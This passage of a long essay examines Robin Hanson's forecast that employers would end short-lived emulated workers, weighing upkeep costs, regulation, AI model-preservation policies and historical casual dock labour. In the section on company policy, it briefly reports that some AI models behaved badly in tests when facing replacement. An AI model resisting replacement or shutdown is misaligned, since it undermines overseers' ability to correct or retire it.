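But this defence works much better against modules than against tireless workers. Engineers would need to know which parts of a mind depend on which to run one part alone, but they might find a useful stimulant just by trying many of them. People drank coffee for centuries without knowing how caffeine affects the brain. The experiments on copies that Shulman described would suit this kind of search, and a few of the right changes could remove much of the need for breaks and leisure.

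Hanson gives a different reply to this possibility in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that breaks keep workers motivated and also make them more productive regardless of motivation. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who build relationships often do better than those who focus only on their immediate task, and love and sex can help form relationships. Employers would therefore gain more by adapting these habits than by removing them. Hanson offers Alexander as an example. Alexander works full time as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays, and Hanson doubts that drugs to narrow his attention would make him much more productive.

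This argument is good for jobs like Alexander's but less so for claims handling. It also weakens Hanson's own case for short-lived copies. If a lawyer has useful ideas about her cases during an evening walk, her employer benefits from the walk. Ending a copy before evening saves the cost of the walk but loses those ideas. The more useful leisure is, the less an employer gains by avoiding it, whether with a stimulant or by ending the copy.

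### How strong the incentive would be

A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post argued that even a small improvement could transform an industry. Suppose engineers alter one emulation so that it does the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, and its copies pay the engineers 5 per cent of their wages. If an hour's wage is $2, the hardware now costs $1.80 and the licence 10 cents, which leaves 10 cents to undercut rivals. The engineers would collect 5 per cent of the industry's wages until somebody found a better design. The commenter concluded that such research would be very profitable and attract many people.

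The profit from research on sleep and leisure, though, would depend on how employers already use copies. Abolishing all upkeep would halve the running time needed per hour of work for a kept worker on a 12-hour day, from 2 hours to 1. For ten day-long copies that share a snapshot, the running time would fall only from 1.1 hours to 1, and for a hundred copies the saving would be about 1 per cent. Employers could use short-lived copies as soon as emulations worked, while alterations would take research. Routine jobs might therefore go to short-lived copies early on, and employers who used them would have little reason to pay for a mind that never slept. Demand for such minds would come mostly from employers who wanted to keep their workers' experience, such as the firm whose lawyers serve different clients.

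Hanson expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two, but he thinks a typical emulation will run at a thousand times human speed. Emulated neuroscientists at that speed would have one or two thousand subjective years to study brains, and their experiments on other emulations could run just as fast. They seem unlikely to still know only a limited set of tweaks by the end. Hanson argues, in defense of his view of artificial intelligence, that extra research spending usually increases progress much less than proportionately, but Alexander complains that the study he cites for this is about government spending on crop research. The premise that researchers will know only a limited set of tweaks is more plausible for the first months of the era than for all of it.

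### Digital workers that are not copied brains

Hanson's premise is about brains that evolved. Engineers who design a worker from scratch don't have to understand a brain first. Alexander points out that inventors rarely succeed by copying biology in detail. Cars use combustion engines instead of mechanical muscles, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane didn't flap its wings. He also notes that humans fly the starfighters in *Star Wars* (1977), although real air forces were already moving away from human pilots by 2016. He suspects Hanson gives humanlike workers a central role for much the same reason.

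When Smigrodzki argued that brains differ from old programs because they learn, Hanson answered that old statistical software would be just as hard to untangle. His analogy partly holds for today's artificial neural networks, since their engineers can't read most of what training has put into them. But the engineers have the network's original design and training method, so they can change either one and train a new version, which nobody can do with a scanned lawyer. Smigrodzki's claim that a few principles build the detailed structure is uncertain for brains, but it is a fair description of how engineers make a neural network.

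A worker of this kind also doesn't need rest unless somebody designs it to. Language models, for example, don't sleep. The limited-tweaks premise therefore gives no reason to expect employers to discard such workers to save on upkeep, and Hanson's "factor of two or three" doesn't apply to them.

Employers might still discard copies to protect secrets or to stop their loyalties from drifting. In most other jobs, the employer would have to decide whether a worker's memories were useful enough to store and carry into the next task. A worker that has just finished a routine claim may have no memories worth saving, even though it could have kept working all night.

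## The case that law and custom would decide

In the arguments so far, an employer ends a copy when that is cheaper than keeping it. A legislature could change those costs by requiring employers to store every finished copy, pay for its retirement, or buy a permit before starting it. The number of copies that employers discard would then depend on policy as well as on fatigue and learning. Hanson's forecast assumes that governments would regulate these markets only lightly.

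Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect the same market pressures as Hanson. They foresee "very frequent erasure" of obsolete digital minds, because an employer that deletes one can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition. But they add that these minds would have short life expectancies "in the absence of subsidy". The minds would be mature and able to live long if somebody paid for their hardware.

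Shulman and Bostrom think this could give short-lived minds a strong claim to assistance. If it is unfair to die young while others live long, a copy that stops after a day could be owed more time or some other compensation. They leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same person. The claim is weaker if the copy is another instance of the same person.

The state could not pay every such claim without limits on copying. Suppose a firm starts 1,000 day-long copies of a lawyer every day, and the state gives each one an extra year of life at human speed. Running the lawyer costs $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year. The firm's copies would cost the state $6.4 billion a year, more than 600 times what the firm spends on their work.

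### Permits and bonds

Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider limits on reproduction. They imagine that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or by issuing a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with this ability, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

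The effect of a bond would depend on which needs it had to cover. A bond for one 12-hour shift would be $24, which the employer has to spend on running the copy anyway. A bond that paid for a century of life at human speed would be about $1.1 million at 1 per cent interest, and no employer would post that much for a day's legal work.

A quota could favour either kind of worker. If employers need a permit for each copy they start, a kept worker uses one permit in a hundred-year career, while day-long copies use one for every shift. In the earlier example, a day-long copy saved its employer $1.80 an hour, or $21.60 over 12 hours, so the kept worker would be cheaper if a permit cost more than that. But if each permit allows one mind to run at a time, a kept worker occupies its permit even while it sleeps, whereas day-long copies could use the same permit for 24 hours of work. A government that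 wanted to prevent overcrowding might choose the second kind of quota, which would encourage employers to discard more copies.

### Consent and inspection

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest further rules that they don't yet endorse. One is that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it is able to give it. They don't think consent is enough, because an employer could engineer it, or could copy one unusually compliant mind until the copies formed a huge exploited underclass. Hanson and Shulman expect markets to find willing workers in much the same way, so a rule that required only consent would hardly affect their forecasts.

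Bostrom and Shulman also want governments to regulate AI reproduction so that nobody creates minds without adequately good lives. They want creators to avoid making minds whose lives would probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist. This would rule out the frightened copy that works obediently until evening, but it might still allow a cheerful one, because a very short life can be good.

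Enforcing these rules would require access to private computers, since an owner could create, mistreat or kill a mind inside one without anybody noticing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that, like Hanson's police spur, would report any crime and then forget what it had seen. A law against short-lived copies might therefore need an exception for the minds that enforced it. Punishment would also need to change, because a mind willing to sacrifice itself has little to fear from a personal penalty. Bostrom and Shulman suggest penalising its creators or obstructing its group's goals.

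The blog post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* argues that some of the propositions are too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It says they seem like an attempt to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world in which its concepts no longer apply. This worry is fair about death in particular. If most of a population regarded ending a copy as mere forgetting, as Hanson expects, custom would support discarding copies, and a law against it might have few defenders. Bostrom and Shulman partly anticipate the objection by accepting that what is good for an AI may differ greatly from what is good for a human.

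### The cost of storing a finished copy

An employer saves money by stopping a copy, because other work can then use the hardware. Erasing the copy as well saves only the cost of storage. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy every five minutes of experience, which would be 144 in a 12-hour shift, so one more at the end should cost little. But the cost would grow as an employer accumulated archives.

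*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) reports Hanson's estimate of how slowly the slowest emulations would run. A mind that runs at half speed needs half as much computing but just as much memory, so slowing it down stops being worthwhile at about the speed where memory costs as much as computing. Hanson put this speed between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. If the middle estimate is right, holding a mind in memory for a year costs about a ten-billionth as much as running it at human speed for a year.

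Suppose the firm with 1,000 day-long lawyers archives every one and prices stay the same. On the highest estimate, storage would add 0.07 per cent to its annual running costs after one year and about 7 per cent after a century. On the middle estimate, it would add less than a thousandth of one per cent after a century.

Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for the most advanced current AIs. They would like developers to store the full state of each running system when it stops or, failing that, enough information to rebuild that state exactly. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this might be reasonable. For the law firm, that would pay for about 16 months of storage on the highest estimate and more than 13,000 years on the middle one.

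A ban on erasing copies would therefore be cheap, but it would hardly change how employers use them. An archived lawyer experiences no more than an erased one unless somebody restarts her, so the ban would matter mainly because it keeps restarting possible. It would be hardest on employers who end copies to protect secrets, such as the company whose auditor has read all its books. Courts might want archives because they preserve what the copies know. Hanson points out that archived copies could help establish what someone knew and intended, so legislators might require them even if they didn't care about the copies' welfare.

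### The cost of slow retirement

Retirement is more expensive because a retired copy keeps running. In the Slate Star Codex review, Alexander supposes that running an emulation at human speed costs $100 a year. At that rate, an hour costs about 1.1 cents, and a year of retirement at a thousandth of human speed costs 10 cents. If savings earn 1 per cent interest, $10 would pay for this retirement forever. That is nearly 900 times the cost of running a copy for an hour.

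In an economy that doubles every month, savings might grow just as fast. An endowment of about 1.2 cents would then earn 10 cents a year, so retiring a one-hour copy would cost about as much as running it for that hour.

The price of hardware drops out of this comparison. If s is the speed of retirement as a fraction of human speed, and r is the yearly interest rate, the endowment costs as much as running the copy at full speed for this many hours:

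hours = 8,766 · s / r

Here 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. For an economy that doubles monthly, r is about 8.3, or 830 per cent. The table gives the result for several speeds.

| Speed of retirement | 1% interest | 50% interest | Economy doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8,766 hours | 175 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 1/1,000 | 877 hours | 17.5 hours | 1.05 hours |
| 1/10,000 | 88 hours | 1.75 hours | 0.1 hours |
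| 1/1,000,000 | 0.9 hours | 0.02 hours | 0.001 hours |

When ten day-long copies share a rested snapshot, each saves its employer 10.8 hours of running time. If the law required employers to retire every copy, day-long copies would cost more than kept workers wherever the endowment for each retirement exceeded 10.8 hours of running time. If retired copies ran at a thousandth of human speed, the rule would end the use of day-long copies in an economy with 1 per cent interest, or even 50 per cent, but not in one that doubled monthly. A much smaller endowment would be enough to rule out one-hour copies, since each needs the same endowment as a day-long copy but saves at most about an hour of upkeep.

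A law that required retirement without setting a minimum speed would do little, because employers could choose a millionth of human speed or slower at trivial cost. Grace writes that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at the slowest speeds. At Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations, a mind that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

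The very small endowments in the last column would also be risky, because monthly doubling might end with Hanson's era of emulations, after a year or two. If interest then fell to 1 per cent and running costs stayed the same, 1.2 cents would pay for another six weeks of retirement, in which the copy would experience one more hour. To be safe, the employer would need extra savings that would grow to $10 by the time growth slowed. That would take another quarter of a cent with a year of monthly doubling left, but about $5 with only a month left. The shortfall would be smaller if hardware rents fell along with interest, as they do in Hanson's growth model.

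Money wouldn't protect retirees from a war, which Alexander thinks could destroy the data centre in what a slowed-down retiree would experience as a couple of minutes. He also describes thousands of copies pooling their retirement funds, after which all disappear except one chosen at random. At 1 per cent interest and a thousandth of human speed, 877 one-hour copies could together pay for one retirement if each contributed the price of an hour. Employers would probably favour this arrangement if a law promised each copy only a chance to retire.

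### Competition between countries

Shulman accepted in 2010 that a country could regulate its own market, but he doubted that the rules would survive competition. Enforcing them might require emulated police. If the economy doubled within weeks, a country that allowed its workers to sacrifice themselves could soon gain an overwhelming economic and military lead. Other countries might drop their rules to keep up, or the less regulated country might impose its values by force.

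Shulman thought such a country would also be more willing to fight. Suppose a first strike would destroy its enemy, but it would lose 90 per cent of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost copies once it had built new hardware, so the loss would be little worse than a normal day's deletions. He made an exception for a world government able to control competition everywhere.

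Fast growth makes small differences between countries matter much sooner. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and a rule on copies makes one take 10 per cent longer to double. If the other doubles every month, it will be more than twice as large after a year. At today's rate of about one doubling every 15 years, the same gap would take 180 years.

This is a serious objection only to rules with a large economic cost. If a ban on erasure made each doubling take 0.1 per cent longer, a country that adopted it would be less than 1 per cent behind after a year. That country would have little reason to repeal the ban, and its neighbours would have little reason not to adopt it too. Compulsory retirement at a thousandth of human speed would be harder to defend when interest rates were low, because it could then more than double the cost of routine work.

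Bostrom and Shulman don't want the most ethically concerned companies or countries to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind, and would prefer many countries to act together. They also note that an organisation of selfless copies could spread across several countries, so no single state could do much to it.

Hanson doubts that states could coordinate the surveillance needed to limit copying, and his doubt is convincing if the aim is to keep wages well above subsistence. A few hidden data centres could supply cheap workers to everyone, so governments would have to find nearly all of them. A rule about copies that have finished their work would need less surveillance, because other employers can still afford to keep their archives if one secretly erases its own. Hanson also writes that many legal regimes could govern the creation of emulations, and that his scenario mainly depends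 on employers usually creating them for jobs worth a few times their hardware cost.

A country could also apply its rules to work sold within its borders, wherever the copies run. A foreign firm that wanted to sell legal services there would have to prove that it had archived its digital lawyers. A firm couldn't avoid the rule by moving its computers abroad unless it also gave up its customers in that country.

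### How state AI laws have fared

American states provide a small test of these arguments, because a company can leave a state much more easily than the country. In 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a law on "algorithmic discrimination". According to Colorado Politics' *AI's rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026), businesses called the law unworkable. At least one major technology company had cited it as a concern before moving to Florida. Legislators delayed the law, then replaced it in 2026 by large majorities. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes the replacement as narrower and focused on automated decisions that have serious consequences for people.

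This looks only partly like the process Shulman described. The governor had doubts about the original law when he signed it, so it might have changed even if nobody had left. The new version also keeps some protections. People can have incorrect data corrected and can ask for a human to review a decision that has harmed them.

Larger markets have had more success. In July 2026, Illinois followed California and New York in requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states have about 20 per cent of the country's population but 40 per cent of its AI market. Illinois went further than the other two by requiring annual outside audits. The industry group TechNet objected to the audits, while the AI company Anthropic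 supported the bill.

The difference between Colorado and Illinois fits the idea that rules last longer when they apply to a market too valuable for companies to lose. The cost of complying probably matters too. Reports and audits are a minor expense for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, as archiving would be for the law firm.

Pressure from a national government can be stronger than competition between neighbours. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to consider withholding broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous". Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29. The new laws also shifted towards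 subjects such as child safety, which the order had exempted. Brennen says only that federal pressure may have caused these changes.

These laws are too recent to show which rules will last, and none of them forces a company to give up a much cheaper way of working. Dock labour reforms, which made employers pay men they had no work for, are a closer comparison to compulsory retirement.

### What laws and companies protect now

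Recent state laws treat AI systems as products for which people are responsible. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused harm autonomously. If a similar rule applied to emulations, a firm whose copied lawyer ruined a client couldn't escape liability by blaming the copy. It would gain nothing legally by deleting her, and might need her archive as evidence.

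New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that limits how chatbots can behave with children. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot may not produce anything that could lead a child to believe it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions. The wording it quotes makes no exception for a system that really had feelings. Both laws protect people, and neither limits an owner's freedom to stop or erase a system.

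Company policy gives the systems themselves some protection. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released or heavily used internal model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Its reasons included the needs of users and researchers and the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences. It also cited safety, because some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

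The Decoder found that the promise to keep weights also appears in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its language model, Claude, should think and behave. In November 2025, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

The costs resemble those of emulations. Anthropic describes storing weights as "small and low-cost", but says the cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in proportion to their number. It therefore archives old models and stops offering most of them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers, explains that retirement frees capacity for new releases and that the company hopes to make past models available again at some point.

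Anthropic made one exception when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. It kept the model available to paying users, and gave it a place to publish essays after the model expressed a wish to share its reflections. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model partly because users and researchers were fond of it, and it doesn't promise to do the same for others. Custom rather than law decided this case, and a digital lawyer that existed for only one afternoon would have had little time to inspire such fondness.

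Anthropic's promise to keep model weights also does not extend to each instance of a model, which is one running session with its own working text. Keeping the weights is like a law firm keeping the snapshot from which it starts its copies of a lawyer. The firm could keep that snapshot and still erase 1,000 lawyers every evening. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer it to store each lawyer as she was when she stopped.

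## What casual and day labour shows

An employer can hire a human worker for the day and let him go in the evening, though it can't copy him. British ports relied on this system until 1967, even though dockers received some pay for idle time from the 1940s. Other trades faced the same choice and kept their workers. The difference between these trades and the ports is evidence about when hiring by the task is profitable.

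### The morning call

*Casual Labour at the Docks* (Mess, 1916) describes how foremen hired men at London's Victoria and Albert Docks. On an ordinary morning, hundreds of men gathered by Custom House railway station before seven o'clock, in groups of 40 to 200. A foreman usually began by reading out a list of "preference" men. If he needed more, he called others he recognised, then picked whoever impressed him most. He gave each man he chose a metal tally. Some foremen held out the last few tallies for the crowd to snatch, and the men complained of torn clothes, kicks and bites.

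Men who got nothing at seven could try again at 7.45 and 8.45, but the next call was not until 12.45. The gaps between the morning calls were too short for most of them to go home, so they waited in pubs or on the street. Mess guessed that about 30,000 men looked for work at London's docks and wharves on an average day, and that about 20,000 found it.

Shipping companies had good reasons to hire this way. A ship might need 400 men when it docked, but if it missed the tide they had no work. Fog or heavy rain could also stop work on ships already in dock. Once work could begin, it had to go quickly, because idle steamships and dock dues were expensive. Shipowners therefore wanted men always at hand but paid only at intervals. A director of one large shipping line called labour "such a bagatelle" in its business.

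The foreman's choice of men also mattered little. The book *Port economics* describes most port labour as needing strength and fitness but no particular training. An employer could replace one docker with another at almost no cost.

### Why each employer wanted spare men

Small employers at the docks had the most to gain from a crowd of men looking for work. *Port economics* explains that these employers kept as few regular staff as possible and took on more men only when they needed them. They also encouraged spare men to stay nearby, since they might need them at short notice and didn't have to pay them for waiting.

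William Beveridge, who later helped to design Britain's welfare state, worked out the consequences of this in *Unemployment: A Problem of Industry* (1909). An early draft was titled *The Unemployed*, and Komine (2017) thinks the new title reflects a change in the argument. Beveridge came to see idle dockers as part of the industry, kept there by its hiring practices. Each wharf needed enough men within reach for its own busiest day. But the wharves were not all busy on the same day, so together they kept more men waiting than the port ever needed at once.

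Suppose the employers at 25 wharves each need 100 men on an average day, with a standard deviation of 20 (the figures are invented). Each employer wants enough men nearby to meet demand two standard deviations above average, which takes 140 men per wharf, or 3,500 in all. If the wharves' busy days are unrelated, their total demand has a standard deviation of only 20 · √25, or 100, so one shared pool of 2,700 men would give the port the same protection. Sharing would cut the reserve beyond average demand from 1,000 men to 200. The reduction would be smaller if fog or tides affected all the wharves at once.

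London's figures for 1913 fit this explanation. The official returns that Mess reports show an average of 15,060 labourers at work each day and 18,228 on the busiest day, only 21 per cent more. If Mess's estimate of 20,000 men at work rose by the same proportion, about 24,200 men would have been enough for the busiest day. Nearly 6,000 of the 30,000 who looked for work would have been surplus even then. This calculation is rough because the returns left out stevedores and many small wharves, and counted a man twice if he worked for two employers in one day.

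The chance of work was enough to keep these men at the docks. Men who would have refused a steady 25 shillings a week stayed for two or three days' work at six shillings a day, which brought in 12 to 18 shillings a week. *Social Insurance* reports a similar system among New York's longshoremen and argues that every industry with irregular work has its own reserve of labour, which leaves many people unemployed even in years when trade is good.

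Employers of digital workers would need spare hardware rather than spare workers. Beveridge's argument about pooling labour also applies to machines, so 25 firms renting from one provider would leave far fewer machines idle than if each bought enough for its own busiest day.

### Paying dockers when there was no work

Beveridge wanted labour exchanges to pool casual labour, which would have meant steadier work for fewer men. *Port economics* reports that dockers distrusted schemes that would remove some of them, and that many preferred a few days' work followed by a few days off. They may have preferred this, but men who had never been offered steady work at the docks had little chance to show otherwise.

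According to The National Archives' *Records of the National Dock Labour Corporation and National Dock Labour Board*, the government ordered every port to register its dockers in June 1940. The National Dock Labour Corporation managed dock labour from 1941, and the National Dock Labour Board took over in 1947 under a permanent scheme. *Cornish Dockers* (2016) explains that the scheme linked the number of registered men to the amount of work at each port and gave them fall-back pay when they had no work through no fault of their own. Employers also had to register if they wanted to use a scheme port and its dockers.

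The 1947 scheme didn't end casual hiring. Registered dockers gained permanent jobs only when the government changed the scheme in 1967, as Bristol Radical History Group notes. Figures that a minister gave Parliament, printed in its official record, Hansard (1976), show how much the industry's structure changed in 1967. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| End of year | Registered dockers | Registered employers | Dockers per employer |
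|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 72,731 | 1,660 | 44 |
| 1955 | 77,743 | 1,641 | 47 |
| 1966 | 60,878 | 1,309 | 47 |
| 1967 | 56,161 | 500 | 112 |
| 1975 | 31,835 | 299 | 106 |

The number of dock employers fell by 62 per cent in 1967, after a new law introduced licences for them. The average remaining employer had more than twice as many dockers as before. A large employer can more easily keep every man busy, for the same reason that 25 wharves together have steadier demand than one. Casual hiring at the docks was therefore partly due to the large number of small firms.

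Making dock jobs permanent did not stop their number from falling. The register shrank by 43 per cent between 1967 and 1975. The main cause was probably the move to containers rather than the new rules, because containers needed far fewer men to load and firms could empty them away from the port.

By the late 1980s the scheme's ports had almost stopped recruiting. They directly recruited only 76 registered dockers in 1988, according to a written answer in Hansard (1989). In another answer in Hansard (1989), a minister said that the scheme's restrictions had helped drive business away from Hull, Goole and Grimsby, while trade had grown much faster at south and east coast ports outside the scheme. He was arguing for the scheme's abolition, and some of the faster-growing ports were also well placed for trade with Europe.

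Dockers began an unofficial strike in April 1989, but Parliament passed the *Dock Work Act 1989* (1989) and the scheme ended on 3 July. By 21 July, employers had made 2,288 former registered dockers redundant or given them notice, a quarter of the men on the register when the scheme ended (Hansard, 1989). Some of them found work with other port employers, but the speed of the redundancies suggests that many firms had been keeping men they didn't want to pay. A law that made employers pay for the retirement of finished copies might likewise lead them to start fewer.

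### Why other firms keep workers through slack periods

Some dockers were much harder to replace. Mess found that stevedores, who stowed cargo, and lightermen, who handled river craft, were much better off than ordinary dockers and seldom applied for relief.

The economist Walter Oi gave a general explanation of such differences in 1962. In a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), he called labour a "quasi-fixed factor". Most of what a firm spends on a worker is wages, which stop when the work stops. But Oi, like Becker, treated the cost of finding and training a worker as an investment, which the firm loses if it dismisses him.

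*Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* puts the theory in two equations. If F is the cost of hiring and training, r is the interest rate, and the sum covers each year t that the firm expects the worker to stay, then:

q = F / Σ (1 + r)^(−t)

value of a worker's output = W + q

Here W is the yearly wage and q is the amount the firm must recover each year to pay for hiring and training. Suppose a worker earns $30,000 a year, costs $6,000 to hire and train, and is expected to stay three years, with interest at 5 per cent. Then q is about $2,200, and the firm will hire him only if it expects his output to be worth at least $32,200 a year. Once it has spent the $6,000, it will keep him as long as his output is worth more than $30,000 a year.

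The firm may even keep him when it has no work for him. Paying him through two months without orders costs $5,000, which is less than the $6,000 it would spend on a replacement. Four months would cost $10,000, so the firm should let him go, assuming he would find another job and not come back. For an ordinary docker, F was close to zero, so his employer gained nothing by paying him through even one idle afternoon.

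The theory predicts that workers who are expensive to hire and train will have steadier jobs and lower turnover. *Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor* reports that empirical tests generally confirmed this. The theory also helped explain why output per worker falls in recessions, which is surprising if firms can dismiss people as soon as orders fall. Biddle (2014), in *The Genealogy of the Labor Hoarding Concept*, describes how economists in the early 1960s came to see this as "labor hoarding", in which firms kept workers they didn't need at the moment because replacing them later would cost more.

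Turnover can also lower the quality of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2022) compared the failure rates of nearly 50 million mobile devices with the rate at which workers had quit the assembly lines that made them. Workers quit most often just after payday. Devices made in those weeks later failed about 10 per cent more often than devices made in the weeks just before payday, when fewer workers quit. Paydays follow a fixed schedule, so a bad week at the factory is unlikely to have caused both the resignations and the faults.

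Temporary staff seem to have a similar effect in hospitals. Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014), in *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, followed nursing units in a large American hospital system and compared their staffing with how long patients stayed. When nurses' average experience on a unit was a year longer, patients' stays were about 1.3 per cent shorter. Units that used temporary contract nurses did worse than the nurses' skill and experience would explain, apparently because the change in staff disrupted the team. The study was not an experiment, so some of this could be because hospitals called in temporary nurses at difficult times.

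Copying would remove much of this cost, since a digital nurse or a whole team could start from a snapshot taken after they had learned the ward. In Oi's equations, F would be little more than the briefing cost. Expensive briefing would be a reason to archive a finished copy, but not to keep it running through a slack period, as Oi's firm does with its workers.

### How much work is casual today

Whiteside argues that the problems Beveridge saw as a young man have returned since full employment ended in the 1980s. Official figures show, though, that most American workers still have continuing jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024) reports that in July 2023, 6.9 million people, or 4.3 per cent of workers, had a "contingent" main job, meaning one that was temporary or that they did not expect to last. The Bureau put the share at 4.9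 per cent in 1995 and 3.8 per cent in 2017.

On-call workers are closer to the dockers, because they work only when an employer needs them. They made up 1.7 per cent of workers in July 2023, and temporary agency workers made up 0.6 per cent. Contingent jobs were most common in farming, fishing and forestry (17.9 per cent) and among the least common in management, business and finance (2.1 per cent). This roughly fits Oi's theory, though farm work is seasonal and would be irregular even if it needed years of training.

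The totals depend heavily on definitions. In 2017, the contingent share was 1.3 per cent under the narrowest official definition, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *DOL Hails Contingent Worker Report* (2018). That definition excluded the self-employed, independent contractors and people who expected their jobs to last more than a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions About Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements July 2023* explains that a student who takes a permanent restaurant job for the summer isn't contingent, because the job would continue without the student. A substitute teacher who has worked for the same schools for years counts as on call, but not necessarily as contingent. The bureau dropped its separate questions about day labourers in 2023.

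Estimates of platform work, which people find through an app or website, vary even more. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US* estimates that 1.6 per cent of adults did it as their main job in the past week, but 4.4 per cent did some in the past six months. Eurofound reports a 2022 pilot survey by the EU's statistical office in which 3 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 had done at least an hour of platform work in the previous year. The same share across the whole EU would be roughly 8.5 million people, but the Council of the EU puts the number at 28.3 million for the same year.

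The period a survey covers affects how many workers it counts, because much of this work is occasional. The Investment Company Institute's *Retirement Asset Ownership Is Widespread Among Gig-Worker Households* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of gig workers in an industry survey from autumn 2025 used gig work to supplement other income. American officials are now testing questions that cover four weeks instead of one. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes an online trial in which 213 people had done app-based work in the past week and 30 more had done some earlier in the month. The longer period added 14 per cent to the count, although the participants came from a paid survey panel and weren't typical of the population.

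All these surveys count people, not jobs. If each on-call worker took 100 engagements a year and everyone else had one continuing job, then among 1,000 workers the 17 on call would account for 1,700 engagements and the other 983 for 983. Most engagements would be short even though almost everybody had a continuing job. The survey figures therefore fit Hanson's claim that most emulations will be short-lived better than his claim that short-lived copies will do most of the work.

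### Buying people instead of sustaining them

Caribbean sugar plantations are a much harsher test of whether the cost of replacing workers determines how employers treat them. While the Atlantic slave trade was open, a planter could replace an enslaved person who died by buying another from a slave ship. In *Thoughts upon the African Slave Trade* (1788), John Newton, a former slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist, recounted what a planter in Antigua had told him in 1751. The planter said people there had calculated that it was cheaper to work enslaved people to exhaustion and buy others than to give them moderate work and enough food to reach old age. On several estates, he said, enslaved people seldom lived more than nine years.

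The calculation compares the price of a person, P, with the number of years that person survives. If better food and lighter work would extend survival from L₁ to L₂ years, a planter who cared only about money would pay for them when their extra yearly cost was less than:

P / L₁ − P / L₂

Suppose the price, P, is £40 and better conditions would extend survival from nine years to 18. The planter would spend at most £2.22 more a year on each person. If the price doubled to £80, he would spend up to £4.44 more. These figures leave out interest, which would lower both limits.

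Historians disagree about how closely planters followed this logic. J. R. Ward argued in *British West Indian Slavery, 1750–1834* (1988) that conditions had started to improve before Britain abolished the slave trade, partly because the price of captives was rising. Newton's story supports the idea that planters made such calculations, but it is second-hand, and he told it as part of a campaign against the trade.

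Britain's ban on the slave trade from 1807 tested whether replacement cost alone determined how planters treated enslaved people. Planters in British colonies could no longer replace the dead with captives from Africa. If replacement cost had been all that mattered, deaths should have fallen and births should have risen until the enslaved population stopped shrinking. The enslaved population of Barbados grew from about 77,000 in 1817 to 83,000 in 1834, but Jamaica's fell from about 346,000 to 311,000 over the same years. Jamaican planters had a strong financial reason to keep people alive, but many either would not change how they ran their estates or could not change enough to offset the effects of sugar work on health and fertility.

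Replacement cost therefore affected the incentive to sustain people but didn't determine the outcome. The incentive would be even weaker for an employer of digital workers, since another copy costs little more than a data transfer. But unlike a planter, the employer would have a financial reason to look after the template the copies are made from, because every later copy inherits its condition.

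### What happens between jobs

Dockers still needed food and housing when there was no work for them. They had to make two or three days' wages last all week, and families, charities and poor relief often made up the difference. The dock companies therefore paid only part of the cost of the workforce they depended on. Ending a copy of a digital worker eliminates the cost of keeping it idle, so its employer would save money without passing that cost on to anybody else.

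The docker also took what he had learned to his next job, which an ended copy can't do. Mess remarked that no dock work is entirely unskilled, as novices soon learned when they squeezed their fingers and strained their muscles. Sometimes another employer benefited from the docker's experience, but he often brought it back to the same dock. Foremen filled their preference lists with men they knew, and some could recognise 400 casual workers by name. Dock employers could hire by the day and still benefit from years of experience, so their success is weak evidence that a firm could discard its workers' memories every evening.

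## How language-model agents are started and discarded today

A language-model agent usually starts with no memory of its last job beyond any notes someone saved for it. Developers start and discard such agents every day, for reasons unrelated to a need for sleep.

A provider loads a language model's weights onto many machines and uses them to answer many customers at once. Each request contains a text, which the model processes in tokens (pieces of roughly four characters) and then extends. Processing a request does not change the weights. To continue a session, the customer's software has to resend the whole earlier text, followed by the new material. Each session is an instance, and it differs from other instances of the same model only in its working text.

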